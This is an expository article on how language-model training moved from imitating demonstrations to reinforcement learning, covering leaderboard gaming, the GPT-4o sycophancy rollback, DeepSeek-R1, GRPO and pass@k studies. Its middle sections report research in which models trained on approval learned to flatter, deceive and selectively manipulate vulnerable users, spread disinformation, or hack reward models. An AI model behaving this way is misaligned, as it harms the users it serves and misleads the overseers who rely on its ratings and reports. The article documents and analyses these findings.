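The win rate more than doubled, which is the source of the study's headline gain of 112%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has no human voters and so cannot show what would happen on the real leaderboard, which is a fair correction to the headline. But Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, so some of the gain would probably carry over. Visitors also repeat prompts, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

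MMLU scores fell only slightly, and fell less with more Arena data, so this experiment gives little reason to think that such training damages a model. But it shows that a model can get much better at Arena's prompts without learning anything that helps on a general test. Arena's prompts also favor some topics over others. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

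All three runs used SFT. A developer could therefore train towards a leaderboard by imitation alone, and avoiding RL would not remove the temptation.

### Llama 4 Maverick and the correction for style

In April 2025, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that when Meta released Maverick to the public, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done so well in the leaderboard's battles.

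Meta had submitted a different version from the one it released. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta described the entry as optimized for chat and said it experimented with all kinds of variants. The article also notes that no rule specifically forbade this. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles. In a statement quoted by The Decoder (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

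In this case, Meta tuned a model to please people and then entered it on a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes. Meta did not publish the training method, so outsiders cannot tell whether the training used Arena's votes. Under Arena's current rules, a developer that wants a score at an early public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it finds a difference.

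LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, had begun to correct for presentation the previous August. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style to the formula:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B+\gamma\cdot z)}}$$

Here $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ contains the weights that voters seem to give them. The entry for length is the difference in tokens divided by the total length of both answers. A 20-token difference is therefore 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The other entries compare the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The fitted $\xi$ then estimates how a model would do against a rival that wrote in the same style.

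Length was the style factor that mattered most. With the rankings adjusted for style, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the list of style features it corrects for. With that change, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected of a model rated 100 points higher. Neither that comparison nor the correction holds the quality of the answers constant. A long answer may be long because it contains the reasoning that makes it right, and correcting for its length would then remove some credit for substance along with style.

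Arena has continued to make corrections. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports two more biases in votes from a new kind of battle, which begins partway through an ordinary conversation. Visitors favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had its own source of votes in ChatGPT's users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, to those users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

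OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually detailed about what went wrong. During RL, the company scores its chat models' answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the sycophancy worse.

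OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not publish how heavily it weighted each reward signal, or results from a version trained without the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI suspected that each change had contributed. The thumbs data was certainly part of the reward, but the only evidence for how much it contributed to the problem is OpenAI's judgement.

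User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI first gave the candidate model to a small number of users and compared it with the existing one. Such A/B tests consider thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and "usage patterns", which OpenAI's account does not define. The users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked good. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

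The two checks were less independent than they looked. If training rewards a model for pleasing users, it will probably do well on a test of whether it pleases users, even if its answers are poor. In a statement quoted in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later said that it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when A/B tests look good.

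### Experiments on training for approval

Five months before the update, Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had trained language models with RL, using feedback from simulated users as the reward. The settings were meant to resemble practical uses of a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users to get good ratings.

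In one experiment, only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate these users while behaving properly with everyone else. A company would have trouble catching this with an A/B test. Even if every vulnerable user switched from a thumbs-down to a thumbs-up, overall approval would rise by just two percentage points, which the company would read as a small improvement.

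El and Zou (2025) also used simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained models to compete for sales, votes and attention on social media. The models misbehaved more as they became more successful.

| What the model competed for | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Votes | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
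| Engagement | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

This happened even when El and Zou explicitly told the models to stay truthful. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is relative to a starting level, so its importance depends on that level. It could mean a rise from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 10 to about 29.

The main limit of both studies is that their audiences were simulated. A language model playing a customer may fall for different things than people would. Real users also learn, complain and leave, as OpenAI found within a weekend. The experiments show that training for approval can produce deception nobody asked for, but not how often this happens in a commercial product, where approval is one reward among several.

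### Did revenue set the reward?

The evidence that developers trained their models to flatter is much better than the evidence that they did so because flattery sells. OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward and let a favourable user test settle a launch decision. Meta tuned a version of Maverick for human preference. Neither company has published anything that ties those decisions to a revenue target.

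A company that sells subscriptions has an interest in whether people come back, and OpenAI did look at usage before it launched an update. But it also had an engineering reason to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a charity with a free chatbot might well have used them too. OpenAI also withdrew a model within days even though its test users had liked it. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI simply maximised approval, although a company protecting its revenue might also withdraw a product that was embarrassing it. Internal records could settle the matter if they showed staff changing the reward to meet a target for usage or sales.

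Even if revenue set these rewards, it would explain only part of the shift away from imitation. Votes and thumbs-up ratings give developers reason to make answers longer, warmer and more agreeable. They give developers less reason to train a model on whether a proof is valid or a program runs, because users cannot easily judge either by reading. Arena's leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, supplements votes with signals such as whether people download the files a model produces and how often they have to ask again. In October, Arena added an index that counts unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

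## What did reinforcement learning on checkable answers add?

OpenAI's o1, released in preview on 12 September 2024, drew wide attention to what RL could do in subjects where a program can check the answer.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

o1 writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that large-scale RL taught the model to use this text to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. The announcement did not describe the algorithm, the training problems or the reward, so we can only infer that o1 learned from checked answers. The inference is a good one because DeepSeek later reached similar scores with a method of that kind.

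The table gives OpenAI's results for o1 and GPT-4o, with one attempt per question except on Codeforces. AIME is a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, Codeforces is a programming contest site, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
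| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.0% | 90.8% |

On Codeforces, GPT-4o rated above 11% of human competitors and o1 above 89%. The gains were much smaller in biology and general knowledge, where answers probably depend more on remembering facts than on long calculations.

OpenAI also published two graphs showing o1's accuracy on AIME rising with computation, one for the computation used in RL and the other for the computation used in answering. Both plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so continued gains along either curve require multiplying the computation used. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%.

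A version with extra training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs for each of six problems. It scored 213 points, better than about half the human contestants. Submitting a random selection of its programs would have scored 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and relied on the contest's own tests to select the best programs, the score rose to 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

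These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RL. OpenAI did not say whether the two models shared a base model, and it tested o1 at its highest setting for answering time. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

### A model trained without demonstrations

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, published far more. It described its reasoning model R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September.

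R1-Zero is the more revealing of the two models DeepSeek describes. DeepSeek trained the 671-billion-parameter base model of DeepSeek-V3 with RL, without any SFT first. The team suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, because people writing out a solution often omit their checking and second thoughts.

The reward had two equally weighted parts. An accuracy reward compared the final answer with the reference answer, or ran the model's program against test cases. A format reward required the model to mark its reasoning and answer separately. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering but gave no advice on how to reason. It avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen them exploited during large-scale RL.

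DeepSeek's reasoning problems for RL included about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The mathematics set contained no proofs, since a program cannot easily check a proof written in ordinary language. When a problem has a numerical answer, the program checks only the final number, which a model can reach by faulty steps.

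### GRPO on a single problem

To turn these rewards into training, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts, and the grader gives each a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

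Suppose the model makes eight attempts and three are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is $3/8=0.375$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375\times0.625}\approx0.484$. Each correct attempt has an advantage of $0.625/0.484\approx1.29$, and each wrong one has $-0.375/0.484\approx-0.77$. Training makes the three correct attempts more likely and the five wrong ones less likely. Every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, including tokens from an approach the model later abandoned.

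If only one of the eight attempts is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65 and the other seven get $-0.38$. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a success rate $\rho$, GRPO's division by the standard deviation multiplies the ordinary RL gradient by about $1/\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. This factor is about 10 for a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries and 2 for one it solves half the time. Rare successes therefore count for more than in ordinary RL, but for less than under the equal-weight version of filtering and fine-tuning described earlier, where the factor for the once-in-a-hundred problem is 100.

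The last step changes the model's parameters to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(w_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the ratio of attempt $y_i$'s current probability to its probability when the model wrote it, and "clip" keeps that ratio within the two limits. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective stops increasing once a correct attempt is 1.2 times as likely as before, or a wrong one is 0.8 times as likely. This limits how much one batch can change the model. DeepSeek used a far looser limit of $\varepsilon=10$ in the first RL stage of the final R1, because a low value stopped many tokens from contributing to the update.

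The KL term also did little to keep R1-Zero writing like its base model. DeepSeek set the term's coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps.

PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, estimates advantages with a second network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, and the prediction is hard to make when the model may reverse its reasoning a thousand tokens later. In a test on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO did much worse than GRPO, which has no such network, at a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning. The benefit of GRPO was therefore mostly that it needed less memory, computation and tuning.

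### What R1-Zero learned

R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised the final score to 86.7%. On another set of mathematics problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

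The answers also grew longer, until the model was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning per problem. The reward did not depend on length, so longer attempts must have been correct more often, and training reinforced them. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one solution, the model broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again.

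DeepSeek presents this as self-evolution, but the team's choices also shaped it. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. The word "wait", which had been rare, became common after about step 8,000, so the longer limit may have contributed to that too. Later research also casts doubt on how much visible reflection helps. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), cites work in which reflection mostly confirmed an answer the model had already reached. Training on text that contained reflection nevertheless made first attempts more accurate.

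R1-Zero also depended a good deal on imitation. Its base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. RL needed a model that could already occasionally produce a correct solution. Researchers disagree about whether RL can do more than make such solutions reliable.

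Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, although it concedes that this misses paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad that was held after its base model's training data ended.

### Why DeepSeek brought some imitation back

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. The model was also poor at writing and at open questions, for which it had received no RL. DeepSeek therefore trained the final R1 in four stages after pretraining.

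R1's training began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. To make them, DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct, legible ones. People rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motive for this step "primarily product-driven", since users preferred reasoning written in the first person. It also says this style may lead people to trust the model too much.

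DeepSeek then applied RL to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward to make the output more readable.

For the third stage, the team collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the model it had just trained. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, many from DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. It then ran SFT on the base model again, using the combined data. The last stage was RL with both verifiable rewards and learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell.

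The table shows scores for R1-Zero, which is a separate model, and for R1 at successive stages of training. CNMO is the Chinese mathematics olympiad, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers to general requests. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after first SFT | After reasoning RL | After second SFT | Final R1 |
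|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The final R1 is a far better assistant and a much better programmer than R1-Zero, but it scores lower on the olympiad and on graduate-level science. Human-style reasoning may have lowered those scores, as the team had suspected it would. The table isn't proof of this, because the two models also differed in their data and amount of RL.

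### Both kinds of training from the same model

In the best-known controlled comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues briefly trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT. They continued training some copies with SFT and others with RL, using equal computation, and then changed something about the task.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. The other task was finding a route through city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The team also varied the city and the colour of the cards. The table gives the percentage correct on the changed tasks. For the direction tests, this is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

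| What changed | Shared starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (pictures) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words (pictures) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Colour of cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while further supervised fine-tuning lowered them all. But when the rules changed, most of the gap between the two methods came from the drop caused by fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added only 3 or 4 points in the card game.

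Part of the gain also depended on letting the RL models revise an answer several times after a checking program identified the errors. In the text version of the card game, Chu and colleagues found that RL raised the score under the new rule by 6 points with ten checks allowed, and by only half a point with one.

The paper's title also makes SFT sound more dispensable than it was. RL without any SFT failed completely on this base model, because the grader could not score its rambling answers. R1-Zero succeeded without SFT, but it started from a much stronger base model. RL also could not fix a model that had already had too much SFT.

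A formula in the survey by Jiang and colleagues helps explain why SFT can do this damage. SFT has the same gradient as RL with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for reproducing the example exactly and zero for anything else. An example to which the model gives probability 0.5 gets a reward of 2, and one at 0.001 gets 1,000, so SFT pushes hardest on the examples least like the model's own writing. The survey describes one remedy, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token. This reduces the imbalance and improves performance on new problems.

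*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, also suggests that SFT's weakness can be partly fixed by filtering the fine-tuning examples. GRPO already does some filtering, because problems the model always or never solves drop out. If a developer can get much of the benefit by choosing examples well, less of RL's advantage comes from the reward itself.

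Hu and colleagues add that the kind of SFT affects what RL can do afterwards. They review experiments on artificial reasoning tasks in which RL carried over to new problems when the earlier SFT had taught basic skills separately, but not when it had taught complete solutions. RL after SFT also recovered part of the lost performance on unfamiliar tasks, but not all of it once the model had overfitted. These findings suggest that SFT and RL depend on each other more than Chu and colleagues' title implies. Developers seem to have reached the same view, since Jiang and colleagues found that studies published from 2023 to 2025 increasingly combined the two.

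### Where the gains were large

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a base model, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the additional RL helped in each field. The comparison is only rough because V3 also had some RL and R1 had new fine-tuning data. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the AIME score rose from 39.2% to 79.8%, and the Codeforces rating from 1,134 to 2,029. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%.

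Software repairs can be checked by running tests. But the tests took so long that DeepSeek did little RL on software repair, and it expected better results once it could do more. So a check has to be quick as well as reliable before a developer can use it millions of times.

R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, but Guo and colleagues thought that an RL environment for tool use would not be hard to build. The street-navigation result is a small example of RL improving a task with many steps. By 2026, Jiang and colleagues listed agents as one of the four main applications of SFT and RL, alongside general question answering, mathematics and code.

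The improvement on writing and general requests had a different source. R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval against V3's 70.0%, and in late January 2025 it shared first place on Chatbot Arena after the correction for style. Most of R1's rise on AlpacaEval came in its last training stage, which included the learned preference rewards. The earlier stage of RL on reasoning problems added less than 6 points on AlpacaEval, and the ArenaHard score fell from 77.0% to 73.2%. OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in its own tests, where people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis but not for some language tasks.

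The gains closely track what the grader measures, as instruction-following scores show. RL on reasoning problems barely changed R1's score on IF-Eval, an instruction-following test, which went from 71.7% to 72.0%. Olmo 3's RL stage also trained instruction following, and the model improved greatly on a similar test.

For writing and other tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on human-annotated examples and kept RL to a few hundred steps. Guo and colleagues describe extending RL to these tasks as an open problem.

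The effect of RL on factual accuracy is still in dispute. On one set of short factual questions in English, R1 scored 30.1% and V3 scored 24.9%, but on a Chinese equivalent R1 scored 63.7% and V3 scored 68.0%. Hu and colleagues report one study in which SFT followed by RL reduced invented facts, while either method alone tended to increase them. In another study they report, RL often increased invented facts even after SFT. They also cite evidence that longer reasoning does not reliably improve a model's factual accuracy.

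## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or make old ones reliable?

R1-Zero's large gain on AIME doesn't show whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. The difference matters to a developer that wants to keep relying mostly on imitation. If RL only makes old abilities reliable, this developer's model can still solve the same problems, but less consistently. The developer might recover some of the lost reliability by having the model try many times and picking the best attempt. If RL creates abilities that imitation did not supply, more attempts won't help much.

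### Counting attempts

Researchers separate the two possibilities by varying the number of attempts. The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts does. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and an RL-trained version solves it in 60%.

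| Attempts | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost exactly 100% |

The models seem to differ hugely in ability when each gets one attempt, but hardly at all when each gets a hundred. The RL-trained model is still ahead for every number of attempts $k$, because on a single problem the model with the higher chance of success per attempt, $p$, is always ahead.

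The order can reverse over a set of problems. If we add a second problem that the base model also solves in 5% of attempts and the RL-trained model never solves, the average pass@1 is 5% for the base model and 30% for the RL-trained one. The base model is ahead from 14 attempts onwards, and leads by 99.4% to 50% at 100 attempts. So a base model that overtakes at large $k$ is a sign that RL has made the other model lose the ability to solve some problems.

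### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B) with versions trained by RL on checked answers. The RL-trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

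The RL-trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had not solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and its starting model had solved all but one of those.

A model given many attempts might also guess the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. On 24 of 25 such problems that the base model had solved, it had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. Guessing is even less likely to explain correct answers in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

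They also tracked one 7-billion-parameter model through its RL training. Omni-MATH here is a set of 821 difficult problems that they kept out of training, and MATH500 is an easier set. All scores are percentages.

| RL steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
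| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The claim that base models consistently score higher at large $k$ is a little too strong. The RL-trained model was a point ahead on MATH500 after 150 steps, and three of the six RL algorithms tested ended level with the base model or slightly above it on Omni-MATH.

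Distillation, in which a 7-billion-parameter model imitated reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, did raise the whole pass@k curve. So imitation can give a model new abilities, at least when it copies a stronger model that someone else has already trained with RL.

Yue and colleagues attribute their result to the vast number of possible answers, which forces the model to try those that pretraining made likely. RL then reinforces the attempts that work. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds that on the problems that most need a new approach, the model produces no correct attempts for RL to reinforce.

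With unlimited attempts, though, a base model would solve every problem, since even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof. So a "new" ability can only mean one that the base model would not show in any practical number of attempts. If RL raised a success rate from one in a million to one in two, few users would care that the base model could already produce the solution.

### Where researchers found new solutions

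ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu, Diao and colleagues, is the best-known evidence for the view that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. According to Hu and colleagues, the study found that a model could produce solutions after RL that were absent from the base model.

The training behind such results was unusually long and varied. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes one such run, which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating R1. NVIDIA trained it on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. To keep the attempts varied, the team sampled at a high temperature and kept a small KL penalty. It also reset the reference model in that penalty when progress stalled. Pass@1 rose by 54.8% on logic puzzles, compared with 14.7% on mathematics. The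 starting model may have been less familiar with puzzles, which would leave RL more to add. But a gain in pass@1 cannot show whether the added solutions were new.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer a way to reconcile the two results (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards). In a typical run the model tries each problem eight times per step. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already

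$$1-(7/8)^{256}\approx 1-1.4\times10^{-15},$$

so more training on that problem cannot raise it. Training still concentrates the model on its favourite solutions, and it may lose rare ones to other problems. The total can then fall even while the model learns to solve something new.

They saw both effects in a 7-billion-parameter model. Early in training, the model began solving some problems that it had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the team updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 ended above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model would learn nothing from such problems under GRPO, but the team scored wrong answers at −1, so training could presumably still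 steer it away from the failed answers.

This is good evidence that a falling pass@256 does not rule out new abilities, but weaker evidence that the abilities were new. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the "unsolvable" problems were probably ones the model could solve, but only rarely.

Other experiments suggest that the earlier stages of training limit how far RL can go. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to solve artificial problems by working forwards, backwards, or in a randomly chosen direction. During RL, the model taught both methods learned which to use for each problem. On longer problems, the forwards-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only model at about 50%, because they had no better method to switch to. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*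 (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems for which a small base model's most likely answer was wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. In one run, though, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper considers a modest real gain in reasoning.

Agents may be different. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The hardest were "bridge" questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. The RL-trained agent and its starting model did equally well on these with one attempt, but the RL-trained agent pulled ahead as $k$ grew. Yue and colleagues had seen the reverse. With 64 attempts, the RL-trained agent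 solved 81 of 100 questions, compared with 77 for the starting model and 73 for a version fine-tuned on demonstrations for the same 200 training problems.

The numbers are small. After RL, the model could solve five more bridge questions but could no longer solve one, and a split that uneven would turn up about one time in five if training made no difference. The comparison with SFT is firmer, since nine questions were solvable only after RL and one only after SFT, which would happen by chance about one time in fifty. But the team assembled the demonstrations from the dataset's annotations, and SFT might have done better with better demonstrations. Zhai and colleagues also attribute the agent's improvement to making better use of what it retrieved, with strategies it already had. Because errors build up over a task with several steps, making each step more reliable can look like a new ability.

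### Finishing, reliability and reach

All these comparisons leave out a practical detail, which is that a model has only so many tokens in which to answer. If it is still reasoning when they run out, it scores zero, whatever it knows. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separates this effect from the rest for 20 publicly released RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each started from a model that already wrote long chains of thought. Yang had every model and its starting model answer physics and mathematics problems eight times each, and split the change in pass@1 into three parts:

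$$\Delta\,\text{pass@1}=\underbrace{(f_{\text{RL}}-f_0)\,a_{\text{RL}}}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_0\,(a_{\text{RL}}-a_0)}_{\text{reliability}}+\text{reach}$$

Here $f$ is the share of attempts that finish within the limit, $a$ is the share of finished attempts that are correct, and the subscript 0 marks the starting model. Reach is the RL-trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the starting model's score on problems that the RL-trained model finished eight times and got wrong every time. The subtraction accounts for luck, since a model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will miss it eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang computes the first two parts without the starting model's all-wrong problems, and adjusts reliability so that nothing counts twice.

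When attempts were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in score. The clearest example is ProRL v2, a later version of the ProRL model. At the 8,000-token limit used in its training, the starting model finished 45% of its physics attempts and ProRL v2 finished 99%. The physics score rose by 17.8 points. Finishing added 20.3 points, reliability subtracted 2.6 and reach added nothing. Reliability fell only because the newly finished problems were harder, and it rose by 2.3 points on problems that both models finished.

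A longer token limit can produce some of the same gains as RL training. Yang selected problems on which RL-trained models finished more often and scored higher than their starting models with a limit of 4,000 tokens. On these problems, the RL-trained models were right 68% of the time, against 44% for the starting models. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models were right 80% of the time.

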